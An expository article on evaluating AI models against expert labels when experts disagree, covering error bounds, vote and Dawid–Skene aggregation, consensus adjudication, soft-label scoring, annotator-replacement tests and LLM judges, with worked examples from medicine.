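Suppose a model and an expert answer the same yes-or-no questions, each with one right answer, and differ on 20% of them. Their error rates must add up to at least 20%. If the tester has separate evidence that the expert is wrong on at most 5% of the questions, perhaps from biopsies in similar cases, the model must be wrong on between 15% and 25%. Without such evidence, the mismatches could be all the model's errors, all the expert's, or a mixture. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, makes a similar point by treating the answer key as one more test taker. When the key conflicts with two graders who agree with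 each other, the tester cannot tell by logic alone whether the key or the graders are wrong.

A model's answer cannot settle which of two disagreeing experts is right. On a yes-or-no question, it has to match one expert's answer, and the resulting 2–1 majority may still be wrong.

Decision rates alone are weaker evidence still. If a model that decided yes in 30% of cases joined the seven judges in the table, and no cases were open, the minimum average error would fall from 12.9% to 11.3%. A model that picked 30% of cases at random would lower it by the same amount. If the model decided yes in 70% of cases, at least 60% of cases would have to be open for neither the model nor any judge to be wrong, and most people would sooner conclude that the model was wrong.

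A model that disagrees with the experts could be better than they are. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly in the same way, so they never disagree. If a third judge who is always right joins them, two of the three possible pairs disagree on every case, even though the share of wrong decisions falls from 100% to 67%. If the third judge were a model, a tester who treated agreement as a sign of accuracy would probably reject it.

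A model may also give different answers to the same question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that language models used as graders were about 86% consistent with themselves across repeated runs, at a setting that allows some randomness. The wording of the prompt and the order of the answers also affected their verdicts. Fischman's bounds still apply to the average behavior of an inconsistent judge. But a tester who runs the model only once on an item cannot tell whether a mismatch with an expert was due to chance.

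### When everyone agrees

All these minimums come from disagreement. If ten experts give the same answer to every question, their error rate could be anything from zero to 100%. For example, ten dermatologists who are shown the same uninformative photograph may all make the same wrong diagnosis.

A tester who treats unanimity as evidence of correctness has to assume something about how experts make mistakes. If three experts are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on one question in a thousand. If they learned from the same faulty textbook, all three could be wrong on one in ten. Their answers would then always match, so the tester couldn't detect the problem from the answers alone.

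Language models may be especially prone to agreeing for the wrong reasons. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading models grade the work of 32 others on 100 tasks. The graders ranked the 32 models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but their scores for individual answers agreed less (0.72). Sharing a rubric structure alone produced 62% of their total agreement. Song and colleagues conclude that the graders often rely on the same surface features instead of the quality of the work. A tester should therefore not count three agreeing models as three independent confirmations.

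Some legal philosophers deny that a unanimous court can be wrong. They argue that if law is a matter of social fact, a consensus among judges makes something the law. Dworkin's followers would reject this, since they think the right answer depends on principles that every judge might misread. The argument doesn't apply to medical diagnosis, where a biopsy can prove a unanimous panel of doctors wrong.

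## Building a reference answer from experts who disagree

Most tests need one reference answer per question, so a tester who has labels from several experts must combine them. The tester can take a vote, let a senior expert break ties, estimate each expert's accuracy and weight the labels accordingly, or have the experts discuss the case until they agree. Different procedures can produce different reference answers from the same labels.

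### Votes and senior tie-breakers

In a majority vote, several experts label each item independently and the tester records the most common label. This works well when the experts are about equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes. If three experts are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%.

A panel's vote can end in a tie or go against the members who are right. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples, reviewed 73 cases of either common warts or squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. All six agreed on 43 cases. They split three to three on five others, so a vote would give no answer for those. In four cases, most of them favored a wart, but the recorded diagnosis was cancer. If the recorded diagnoses were right,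 a tester who used the vote as the reference would penalize a model for correctly identifying those four cancers.

With a senior tie-breaker, two experts label every item and a more experienced colleague decides the ones they dispute. On a yes-or-no question, this gives the same answer as a majority vote among the three, because the senior expert has to side with one of the others. The senior expert saves time by reading only the disputed items. With more than two possible answers, the senior expert can also choose one that neither colleague gave.

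The senior expert's personal standard then settles every dispute. If Psychiatrist C from the first section had been the tie-breaker, all 163 replies that A passed and C failed would have failed. The senior expert also never sees the items on which the first two experts made the same mistake.

*Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (2018) compared these procedures on photographs of 129 eyes. Readers graded damage from diabetes in three ways: two readers with a senior tie-breaker, a majority of three or more readers, and a single reader. The researchers then repeated each procedure to see whether it gave the same grades, but this did not test whether the grades were correct. Agreement between the two runs (weighted kappa) was above 0.8 for all three procedures and highest for the majority vote. However, the majority vote left 11% of images ungradable, against 1.5%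 for the other two, and the researchers recommended the tie-breaker.

### Estimating each expert's accuracy

A vote counts a careless expert as much as a careful one. A tester who knew which experts were careful could make a better guess at the right answers, but the tester would need a way to identify those experts without already knowing the answers. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that uses only the experts' labels to estimate the right answers and how careful each expert is at the same time.

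For yes-or-no questions, the Dawid–Skene model has three kinds of unknown: the share t of items whose true answer is yes, each expert j's sensitivity sⱼ (the chance of saying yes when the true answer is yes), and each expert j's specificity rⱼ (the chance of saying no when the true answer is no). *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) describes this version and uses it to combine the outputs of several seizure detectors.

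For each item i, let Yᵢ be the probability of the experts' answers if the truth is yes. It is a product with one factor per expert: sⱼ if expert j said yes and 1 − sⱼ if expert j said no. Let Nᵢ be the probability of the same answers if the truth is no, with factors of 1 − rⱼ for a yes and rⱼ for a no. The likelihood of all the labels is then

L = ∏ᵢ [t Yᵢ + (1 − t) Nᵢ]

The aim is to find the values of t, sⱼ and rⱼ that make L as large as possible. The method starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

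1. Estimate the answers. The probability that item i is a yes is wᵢ = t Yᵢ / [t Yᵢ + (1 − t) Nᵢ].
2. Estimate the experts. The new t is the average of the wᵢ. The new sⱼ is the sum of wᵢ over the items that expert j marked yes, divided by the sum of wᵢ over all items. The new rⱼ is the sum of 1 − wᵢ over the items that expert j marked no, divided by the sum of 1 − wᵢ over all items.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. When there are more than two possible answers, each expert has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true answer.

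Suppose three radiologists, Ames, Boyd and Cole, label 100 scans. The table shows how often each pattern occurs, with yes and no equally common in every row. The last column gives the model's final estimate.

| Pattern | Scans | Majority answer | Estimated chance that Ames is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 34 | Everyone's | 95% |
| Ames and Boyd against Cole | 24 | Ames's | 90% |
| Ames and Cole against Boyd | 24 | Ames's | 90% |
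| Boyd and Cole against Ames | 18 | Boyd and Cole's | 80% |

Ames agrees with each colleague on 58 scans, but Boyd and Cole agree with each other on only 52, barely more than chance would produce. The model fits these counts best if Ames is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. When Boyd and Cole outvote Ames, Ames's vote alone gives odds of 9 to 1 for Ames's answer. Boyd's and Cole's votes each give odds of 1.5 to 1 for the other answer, or 2.25 to 1 together. Dividing 9 by 2.25 leaves odds of 4 to 1 for Ames's answer, so the model's answer differs from the majority's on all 18 of those scans. If the estimates are right, the majority is correct on about 79% of the scans and the model on 90%.

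The model reaches this result over several rounds. If it starts from the majority vote, it first estimates that Ames is 82% accurate and the other two are each 76% accurate, which gives Ames only a 31% chance of being right when outvoted. That chance passes 50% on the sixth round and eventually settles at 80%.

The labels would fit equally well if every estimated answer were reversed and Ames were right only 10% of the time. A tester has to rule this out by assuming that the experts are better than chance. *SkillAggregation* (2024) does this by starting each expert's sensitivity and specificity at values between 0.5 and 1.

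Even then, labels from only two experts cannot determine the answer, because there are five unknowns (t and two rates for each expert) and the four possible pairs of answers supply only three independent frequencies. The *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two language models, so it started from 400 human labels and a prior expectation that the models would usually be right.

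The method can work well when every item has a true answer. *BayesPath* (2026) applied an adapted version to an AI system that identifies organs from microscope slides. Without access to the right answers, the method found the system's main mistakes, such as labeling heart tissue as muscle. The researchers could confirm this because they knew which organ each slide came from.

### When experts share a school of thought

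The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each item has one true answer and that, given that answer, experts make mistakes independently of one another. *ExeCRE* (2026), which uses the model to rate computer programs, states the independence assumption. This assumption can fail when cases are hard or when experts have shared training.

Suppose Boyd and Cole had the same teacher and always give the same answer. Ames is still right 90% of the time, the other two are right 60% of the time, and Ames agrees with them on 58 scans. The best-fitting estimate is now that Boyd and Cole are always right and Ames is right 58% of the time. The estimate is wrong because the model counts Boyd and Cole's shared opinion as two independent ones.

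A tester could not detect this from the model's fit, because the model fits both versions of the example perfectly. Three experts' yes-or-no answers form eight patterns, which give seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns. With four experts there are fifteen independent frequencies and nine unknowns, so a bad fit can at least reveal that something is wrong.

If a question has no single right answer, the method treats a difference between schools of thought as a difference in competence. Suppose six doctors follow a guideline that recommends treating borderline cases and four follow one that does not. All ten would treat 40 of 100 patients and leave another 40 untreated. The remaining 20 are borderline, so the six would treat them and the four would not. The best-fitting estimate is that the six never make mistakes and the four miss a third of the patients who need treatment.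 If seven of the ten had followed the second guideline, the estimate would have been that the other three overtreat.

A tester who knows which experts trained together can give each school one vote. *BayesPath* similarly counts its AI system's repeated answers about one slide as a single vote. Counting by school doesn't decide which school is right, and with two schools it may leave a tie, which is probably the more accurate record.

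### Discussion until the experts agree

Votes and statistical models use the experts' first labels unchanged. In adjudication by discussion, experts first label the items independently, then explain their disagreements to one another and revise their answers. The result is an agreed label or, if the procedure allows it, a record that they could not agree.

The best-known test of this approach in medical AI is Google's *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a study of diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then met to discuss every disagreement until all three agreed.

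The individual specialists had originally caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease that the consensus identified. Their majority vote caught 88.1%, so the remaining 11.9% were identified only through discussion. Each specialist's specificity was 99%, so false alarms were rare.

Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the photographs. Their majority grade differed from the consensus in 193 cases, and a retina specialist looked for the cause of each mismatch. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved artifacts such as dust on the lens, and 16% were disagreements over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a hemorrhage. Discussion is well suited to resolving missed microaneurysms and artifacts, because one expert can point to something the others overlooked.

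Some of the specialists' disagreements were about definitions. Some specialists counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the center of the retina as a sign of swelling that needed referral, while the protocol set the limit at one. The grading scale also had gray areas, and the three resolved many disputes only after agreeing on more precise boundaries. In those cases the specialists partly wrote the rules they then applied, and another panel might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

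The "missed" 11.9% shows only how often discussion changed the majority's answer, because the consensus came from the same three people, without an outside test such as a retinal scan. Many of the changes were surely corrections, since graders often overlook small lesions, but we can't tell from the study exactly how many were.

The model's measured improvement also depended on the reference. When Krause and colleagues trained it on sharper images, its AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose by only about 0.01 against the specialists' majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against their consensus. A developer using the vote might have dismissed a real improvement. However, the researchers had also tuned the model on 3,737 images graded by discussion, so part of the gain may have come from the model learning to imitate how such panels grade.

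A later study, *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019), tested whether different panels reach the same consensus. Five panels, each with three retina specialists, graded the same 499 images. One panel used the earlier procedure, and the other four worked remotely, taking turns to review disputed images until they agreed. The remote panels' grades showed high agreement, and panels that used a checklist of individual features needed fewer rounds of review. This is reassuring about ambiguous images, although all the panels used the same grading scale.

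Both studies sought a consensus on every image. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) instead let participants call a dispute irresolvable. Their 316 participants were online workers, not experts. Some judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. Others judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, a task with official definitions. The researchers put people who disagreed into groups of three, and each group exchanged written arguments in two rounds. Every member then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable".

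Across 308 groups, agreement was less likely when members blamed the dispute on subjectivity, vague definitions or contradictory evidence. With other factors held constant, the odds of agreement were about 88% lower if everyone in a group called the case subjective than if nobody did. For vague definitions and contradictory evidence, they were about 77% lower. But members gave these explanations after the discussion, and people who have just failed to agree may be more likely to call a question subjective. The sarcasm disputes were not statistically significantly harder to resolve than the others.

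Discussion improved accuracy on 25 sentences with known answers. Workers who only reconsidered their labels, or who saw others' votes without discussing them, did not improve significantly. The arguments themselves seem to have helped, though the two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people.

Schaekermann and colleagues also checked for groupthink, the tendency to go along with the majority. Groups that began with a two-to-one split were about as likely to adopt the majority's label as not, which the researchers took as evidence that their procedure discouraged conformity. This evidence is weak because the groups that did not adopt the majority's label include those that never agreed as well as those the dissenter won over. The workers also knew they could earn a bonus if the whole group gave the correct answer, which may have encouraged some to give in. A tester who uses discussion should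 keep the experts' original labels, since the final consensus does not show whether a dissenter was persuaded or just gave up arguing.

### Keeping several possible answers

Stutz and colleagues instead kept the disagreement in the reference. Their dataset has 16,225 skin cases, 1,939 of them in the test set, and 419 conditions. Each case has up to three photographs and opinions from at least three dermatologists. A dermatologist could list several possible conditions (a differential diagnosis) and rate their confidence in each. Confidence scores are not comparable between doctors, so the researchers used only the order of the conditions, including ties.

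In one case, six dermatologists looked at a lesion. Five listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Four listed hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, but tended to rank it higher. The standard method gives a doctor's first choice one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point, with ties sharing the points. It then adds the points and converts the totals into shares. Hemangioma gets 33% and melanoma 27%, so hemangioma becomes the reference answer. A model that names hemangioma among its top three conditions gets full credit, even if it leaves out melanoma.

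Six other dermatologists might well have put melanoma first. Stutz and colleagues therefore treat the shares, which they call plausibilities, as uncertain, and generate 1,000 sets of shares compatible with the doctors' opinions. One of their two methods scatters the new shares around the standard ones, more widely if the tester trusts the doctors less.

The other, the Plackett–Luce model, treats each doctor's ranking as a series of draws from the hidden shares. If three conditions have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, a doctor ranks the first condition top with probability 0.5. The doctor then ranks the second condition next with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6, so the probability of the whole ranking is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. The method infers from the rankings which shares could have produced them.

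To score a model, the tester finds the leading condition in each of the 1,000 sets and checks whether the model's top three include it. The share of successes, averaged over all cases, is the *uncertainty-adjusted accuracy*. For the lesion above, one model's top three were hemangioma and two kinds of mole, and it scored 0.70 under Plackett–Luce and 0.52 under the other method. A second model, whose top three included both hemangioma and melanoma, scored 1.00 and 0.99. The standard method would have given both models full credit.

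In at least a quarter of the test cases, the leading condition was significantly uncertain. At a medium level of trust, a model's accuracy on the whole test varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favorable sets of shares. A developer should therefore be cautious when one model beats another by two points on a single set of reference answers, although the same set may raise or lower both models' scores.

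The researchers compared four models, and their ranking changed when the test became stricter. The looser test checked whether the leading condition was anywhere in a model's top three. The stricter one required the model's top two or three conditions to match the leading two or three in each set of shares. Scores fell sharply, much more than the doctors' uncertainty alone would explain. The models had learned to find the most likely condition but were poor at choosing the next most likely ones, which matter to a doctor deciding what else to rule out.

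Stutz and colleagues conclude that standard evaluation overstates performance. The size of the overstatement depends on how much the tester trusts the doctors, which can't be determined from the labels. Complete trust gives the same result as the standard method, with a single set of shares and no uncertainty. They report results at several levels of trust, which is more honest than choosing one but leaves a hospital without a single score. Their Plackett–Luce model also assumes that the doctors' rankings are independent given the true shares, so three dermatologists with the same blind spot would count as three separate opinions.

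Even a thousand dermatologists might only establish that the profession splits 55 to 45 between two conditions. The diagnosis would still be uncertain, even though we would know which condition most dermatologists favor. Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most uncertain cases blamed most of the disagreement on missing information or inconclusive photographs and only a little on mistakes.

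Researchers still combine several dermatologists' opinions in this way. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, three dermatologists gave differential diagnoses for each case, with confidence scores from 1 to 5. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared models with individual dermatologists, and to keep the comparison fair, it had to leave each dermatologist's own opinion out of the reference. The public labels did not separate cleanly by doctor, so the researchers had to reconstruct which doctor had given which answer. They could do this for only 78 of 318 suitable cases and had to drop the other 240, in which the doctors were more confident and named fewer conditions. If the dataset had kept each doctor's answers separate, the comparison could have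 covered these easier cases too.

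## Scoring a model when the experts are split

Suppose 70% of a large group of experts answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and a tester scores a model by checking whether its answer matches that of a randomly chosen expert. A model that always says yes will match 70% of the time. A model that answers in the same proportions as the experts, saying yes 70% of the time and no 30%, will match 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

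When 70% of experts say yes and 30% say no, two experts picked at random agree 58% of the time. A model can agree with experts more often than that, up to 70% of the time, by always siding with the majority. A model that scores 70% doesn't necessarily know more than the experts, because any expert who said yes would get the same score.

A model can also score higher on accuracy by hiding the split. The model that always says yes gives no hint that three experts in ten disagree, yet it outscores the model whose answers reflect the disagreement. If the tester uses the majority vote as the reference answer, the first model scores 100% and the second 70%, so the gap grows from 12 points to 30.

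### Scoring the whole split

A tester who wants the model to report the disagreement among experts can use a *soft label*, a reference answer that gives the distribution of expert answers, such as 70% yes and 30% no. The model also reports a distribution, and the tester measures how far it is from the experts' distribution.

Let pₖ be the share of experts who give answer k, and qₖ the share the model predicts. Three common measures are:

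- Cross-entropy: −Σ pₖ ln qₖ.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence: ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ), where mₖ is the average of pₖ and qₖ.
- Manhattan distance: Σ |pₖ − qₖ|.

Lower is better for all three. The table applies them to the 70% item. The accuracy column assumes that the model answers in the proportions it reports.

| Model's report for yes | Accuracy against a random expert | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon | Manhattan |
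|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 69.6% | 1.39 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 70% | Infinite | 0.17 | 0.60 |

All three measures give their best score when the model reports the true split, whereas accuracy keeps rising as the model becomes more one-sided. They differ most in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a model that rules out an answer some experts gave receives a very large penalty. Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 1, and it barely distinguishes a report of 99% from one of 100%. A hospital should probably prefer cross-entropy if it worries that a model will dismiss a diagnosis some of its doctors would make.

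The best possible cross-entropy, which is the lowest, depends on the item. A model that exactly reports a 70–30 split among experts scores 0.61, while a model that gives only 60% to an answer every expert chose scores 0.51, which looks better.

The main public contest for such predictions is a series of shared tasks called Learning With Disagreements, or LeWiDi. Earlier editions used cross-entropy, but the third dropped it because research had found that it has several counterintuitive properties (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). The organizers replaced it with two distance measures rather than with Jensen–Shannon divergence. They used Manhattan distance for two datasets with unordered labels, one on irony and one on whether one sentence follows from another. For two datasets with rating scales, on sarcasm and paraphrase, they used Wasserstein distance,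 which measures how far along the scale the model's predictions would have to move to match the annotators' ratings. If everyone rated an item 4, the Wasserstein distance is 1 for a prediction of 5 and 9 for a prediction of −5, whereas Manhattan distance would treat the two errors as equal.

The disagreements in these datasets can be extreme. Four annotators used a scale from −5 to 5 to rate whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" paraphrases "Have you ever seen an alien?" They gave it −3, −1, 4 and 5. A model that predicted 1, which is close to their average but which none of them chose, would be off by 3.25 points on the Wasserstein measure.

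Fifteen teams submitted predictions. In a second task, they had to predict how each annotator would label each item. The three best teams overall built their distributions from these individual predictions. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, the winning team gained a great deal from giving its model examples of each annotator's earlier labels, but adding the annotator's demographics barely helped. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the contest does not show whether the systems could predict the labels of new annotators.

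Manhattan distance has its own weakness when few people label each item. Suppose the true split is 70–30 in favor of yes and only five people answer, which is about the average for the irony dataset. The observed share of yes answers is more likely than not to be 80% or higher, so a model minimizes its expected distance by reporting 80% rather than 70%. With one person per item, its best report would be 100%, and it would again score better by hiding the split. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, since its average over many single labels is still lowest when the model reports the true split.

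### The model as one more expert

Another approach is to compare how much the model disagrees with the experts to how much the experts disagree with each other. Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues proposed an early version for medical images in *Discrepancy Ratio* (2020). In the simplest form, the tester divides the model's average disagreement with the experts by the experts' average disagreement among themselves. For the 70% item, a model that always answers yes disagrees with 30% of the experts, and two random experts disagree 42% of the time, so the ratio is 0.71. A ratio below 1 means the model is closer to the experts than they are to each other.

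On two imaging tasks, Lovchinsky and colleagues found that their models greatly exceeded average human performance and beat the best experts in the data. They measured performance by how closely answers matched the group's, so a model that sided with the majority more reliably than any single doctor would get this result even if the majority was wrong.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a statistical test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. It requires at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. The procedure has four steps:

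1. Set one person aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person set aside.
2. Let f be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and h the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both.
3. Test the null hypothesis that f ≤ h − ε against the alternative that f > h − ε. The margin ε is an allowance for the fact that the model is cheaper.
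4. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The margin, ε, lets a model pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it would replace. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, presumably because experts cost more. If an expert does at least as well as the model on 90% of items and the model does at least as well as the expert on 75%, the 15-point gap is within the 0.2 margin. The test is therefore most lenient when a model is compared with experts, though a hospital might reasonably want it to be strictest there.

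Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, were tested on ten datasets. On every dataset except MT-Bench, at least one model passed with some method of prompting. Success also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features involving color, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

Calderon and colleagues also proved that, when the labels are categories, the ideal model under their test gives the majority's answer on every item. For the 70% item, it would always output "yes". The test is a sensible way to decide whether a model can replace one member of a panel whose votes the tester will combine anyway, but it doesn't show whether the model can predict where experts disagree.

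The original test requires the same people to label all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. The model passes if the fall is reliably smaller than a tenth of the human disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha. If the humans' alpha is 0.80, the fall must be less than 0.02, and if it is 0.30, less than 0.07.

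The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of the 201 pairings with a standard prompt, and in 47% with each model's best prompt. One dataset had known correct answers, which people gave 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are nearly always right, but we can learn little from it about questions that experts often get wrong.

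When people barely agree, the test becomes too easy. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once the humans' alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. A model can also pass while ignoring a minority. On a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, four models passed against the whole pool of raters. When the researchers required a pass within each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed, all in the Latinx group.

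### Why divided items hide weak models

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, offer a simple probability model of what happens to scores when experts disagree. Suppose the reference is the majority's answer, and any one expert gives that answer with probability p, independently on each item. The expert's chance of matching at least r of N reference answers is then

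P(score ≥ r) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from r to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of N. If nine experts in ten agree on each of 100 items, an expert has a 99% chance of scoring at least 80%. If only six in ten agree, the chance is about 1 in 60,000. The expert would average 60%, and someone flipping a coin would average 50%. A test made of such items can hardly tell the two apart, especially if it is short.

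Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend grouping items by how much the experts agreed and reporting a score for each group. They did this with 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the reference answers, three others were the human comparison, and Gemini 3 was one of the models. The table shows how often each correctly reported whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker.

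| Reference radiologists' vote | X-rays | Gemini 3 | Other radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 50 | 62% | 67% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 77% | 90% |
| 5–0 | 345 | 72% | 98% |
| All | 500 | 72% | 93% |

Gemini trailed the radiologists by only 5 points on the most disputed X-rays, but by 26 on those where all five agreed. A test made up only of disputed cases would have made the model look nearly as good as a doctor.

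Elangovan and colleagues' other examples are weaker. For enlarged hearts, Gemini's overall F1 score was almost the same as the radiologists' (0.66 versus 0.68). On the 162 X-rays where the five agreed, it was half as high (0.35 versus 0.70), but the published percentages imply that only six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart. The researchers also analyzed about 200,000 German mammograms but had no independent doctor to compare with the AI. They used one of the two doctors whose labels formed the reference, so the "human" score was bound to be 100% whenever those two agreed.

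A model that predicts the majority's view will score better than one that answers as a typical expert would. Suppose the profession is split 60–40 on every item and the reference is the majority vote of five experts. A model that always gives the profession's more popular answer will match the reference 68% of the time, compared with 54% for a typical expert and 50% for a coin flip. Divided items can therefore separate good predictors of opinion from bad ones, but not by much. With a 90–10 split, the first two scores rise to 99% and 89%, while the coin flip stays at 50%.

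Elangovan and colleagues say that grouping becomes critical when overall performance is below 80%. They support this rule of thumb by saying that a coin flipper has a 2% chance of reaching 80% on 30 items, but their own formula gives less than 0.1%. Grouping takes so little effort that a tester with several labels per item might as well always do it.

### Stable rankings and the number of raters

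Developers often care more about whether a model beats a rival than about its exact score, and the result can depend on which experts were on the panel. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) measure how much a ranking of models changes when the panel does. They rank the models using all the annotators, drop some annotators at random, and rank the models again. They compare the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The ranking's stability is the average tau over many random draws.

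Majority votes can make a ranking unstable because a reply that wins by one vote may lose all its credit when one annotator leaves. STABLEVAL makes the same kind of estimates as the Dawid–Skene method, but it keeps each reply's probability of being correct instead of rounding it. A reply that is 70% likely to be correct earns its model 0.7 of a point, whereas a method that picks the more likely answer would award a full point.

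On MT-Bench, where only 17% of responses had unanimous ratings, STABLEVAL gave the most stable ranking of six models and majority voting gave the least stable. On two datasets with more agreement, every method gave perfectly stable rankings, but each dataset had only two systems to rank. On a small set of medical summaries, Bonagiri and colleagues found STABLEVAL slightly less stable than voting.

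A ranking can be stable and still be wrong, as it would be if models were ranked alphabetically. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary Dawid–Skene method had lower error than STABLEVAL in simulations with known answers. Both methods also assume that annotators make mistakes independently, so a bias that most annotators share will remain when a few of them leave.

Adding annotators also makes results more repeatable, but it uses money that could pay for more items. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's Korn and Welty (2026) simulated this trade-off using real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and similar subjects. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of annotators per item from 1 to 500, and checked which combinations reliably detected a real difference between two models.

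Korn and Welty found that adding items helped more than adding raters when the measure was accuracy against the majority vote, but that adding raters helped more when the measure used the full range of opinion. They conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

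Arithmetic supports the point about raters. If 70% of raters would say yes and 30% no, a panel of five will have a majority for no about 16% of the time, and its share of yes answers will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. With 20 raters, the typical error is about 10 points. But Korn and Welty's figures come from subjects on which ordinary people can give an opinion. Few testers could afford ten retina specialists for every photograph, so soft labels in medicine will often be rough estimates.

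### Language models as judges

Many testers now use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades the outputs of another model. They usually validate the judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, which raises the same problems.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen built the UPHELD dataset from dialogues by professional scriptwriters (*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, 2026). Language models wrote alternative versions of individual turns, and five people compared each version with the original. A judge giving yes-or-no verdicts matched the people's most common answer 93% of the time when all five agreed. Its accuracy fell to 80% when three or four agreed and to 75.5% when only two did. For a judge using a five-point scale, the figures were 63%, 38% and 34%.

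Subasic and colleagues take this as a sign that human disagreement measures how difficult an item is. That is probably part of the explanation, but when only two out of five people chose the "winning" answer, a different five might have produced a different winner. Some of the judge's apparent errors on those items must come from the reference.

LLM judges can also fail where people see a clear difference in quality. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o was given the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, then graded papers that language models had written for a Polish legal qualifying exam. It gave Claude's paper 90 points and Bielik's 85, though the researchers describe Bielik's as much worse. It consistently gave higher scores than the examining committee and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee had pointed out.

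Scoring is also difficult when a single rater thinks more than one rating is defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, where the rater must pick one option, with a *response set*, where the rater selects every option that seems reasonable.

Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Thirty find only "yes" reasonable, 30 find only "no" reasonable, and 40 would accept either. If those 40 all choose "no" when forced to pick, the tester records 30% "yes". If raters instead give response sets, marking every answer they find reasonable, the tester records that 70% accept "yes" and 70% accept "no". A website that removes comments when at least half of raters find "toxic" a reasonable description would keep this comment if it used the forced choices and remove it if it used the response sets.

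When raters and judges see more than one option as reasonable but must pick one, people and language models may pick differently, and this affects the choice of judge. A judge that agrees with the raters about which options are reasonable could look inaccurate because it leans toward yes when forced to choose. Another judge could look accurate because it happens to lean the same way as the raters.

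Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. Standard validation selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports a gap of up to 31%. A tester can avoid much of the problem by collecting response sets, or by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. The tester must still decide how to treat a comment for which most people would accept either "toxic" or "harmless".

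### Matching opinion and being right

One objection to soft labels is that a model can predict what experts think without being right. Suppose 70% of radiologists call a lump harmless, 30% call it cancer, and a biopsy then finds cancer. A model that reports the same 70–30 split has a cross-entropy of 0.61 against the radiologists' split, the lowest possible, while a model that reports a 99% chance of cancer scores 3.23. Against the biopsy result, the first model scores 1.20 and the second scores 0.01.

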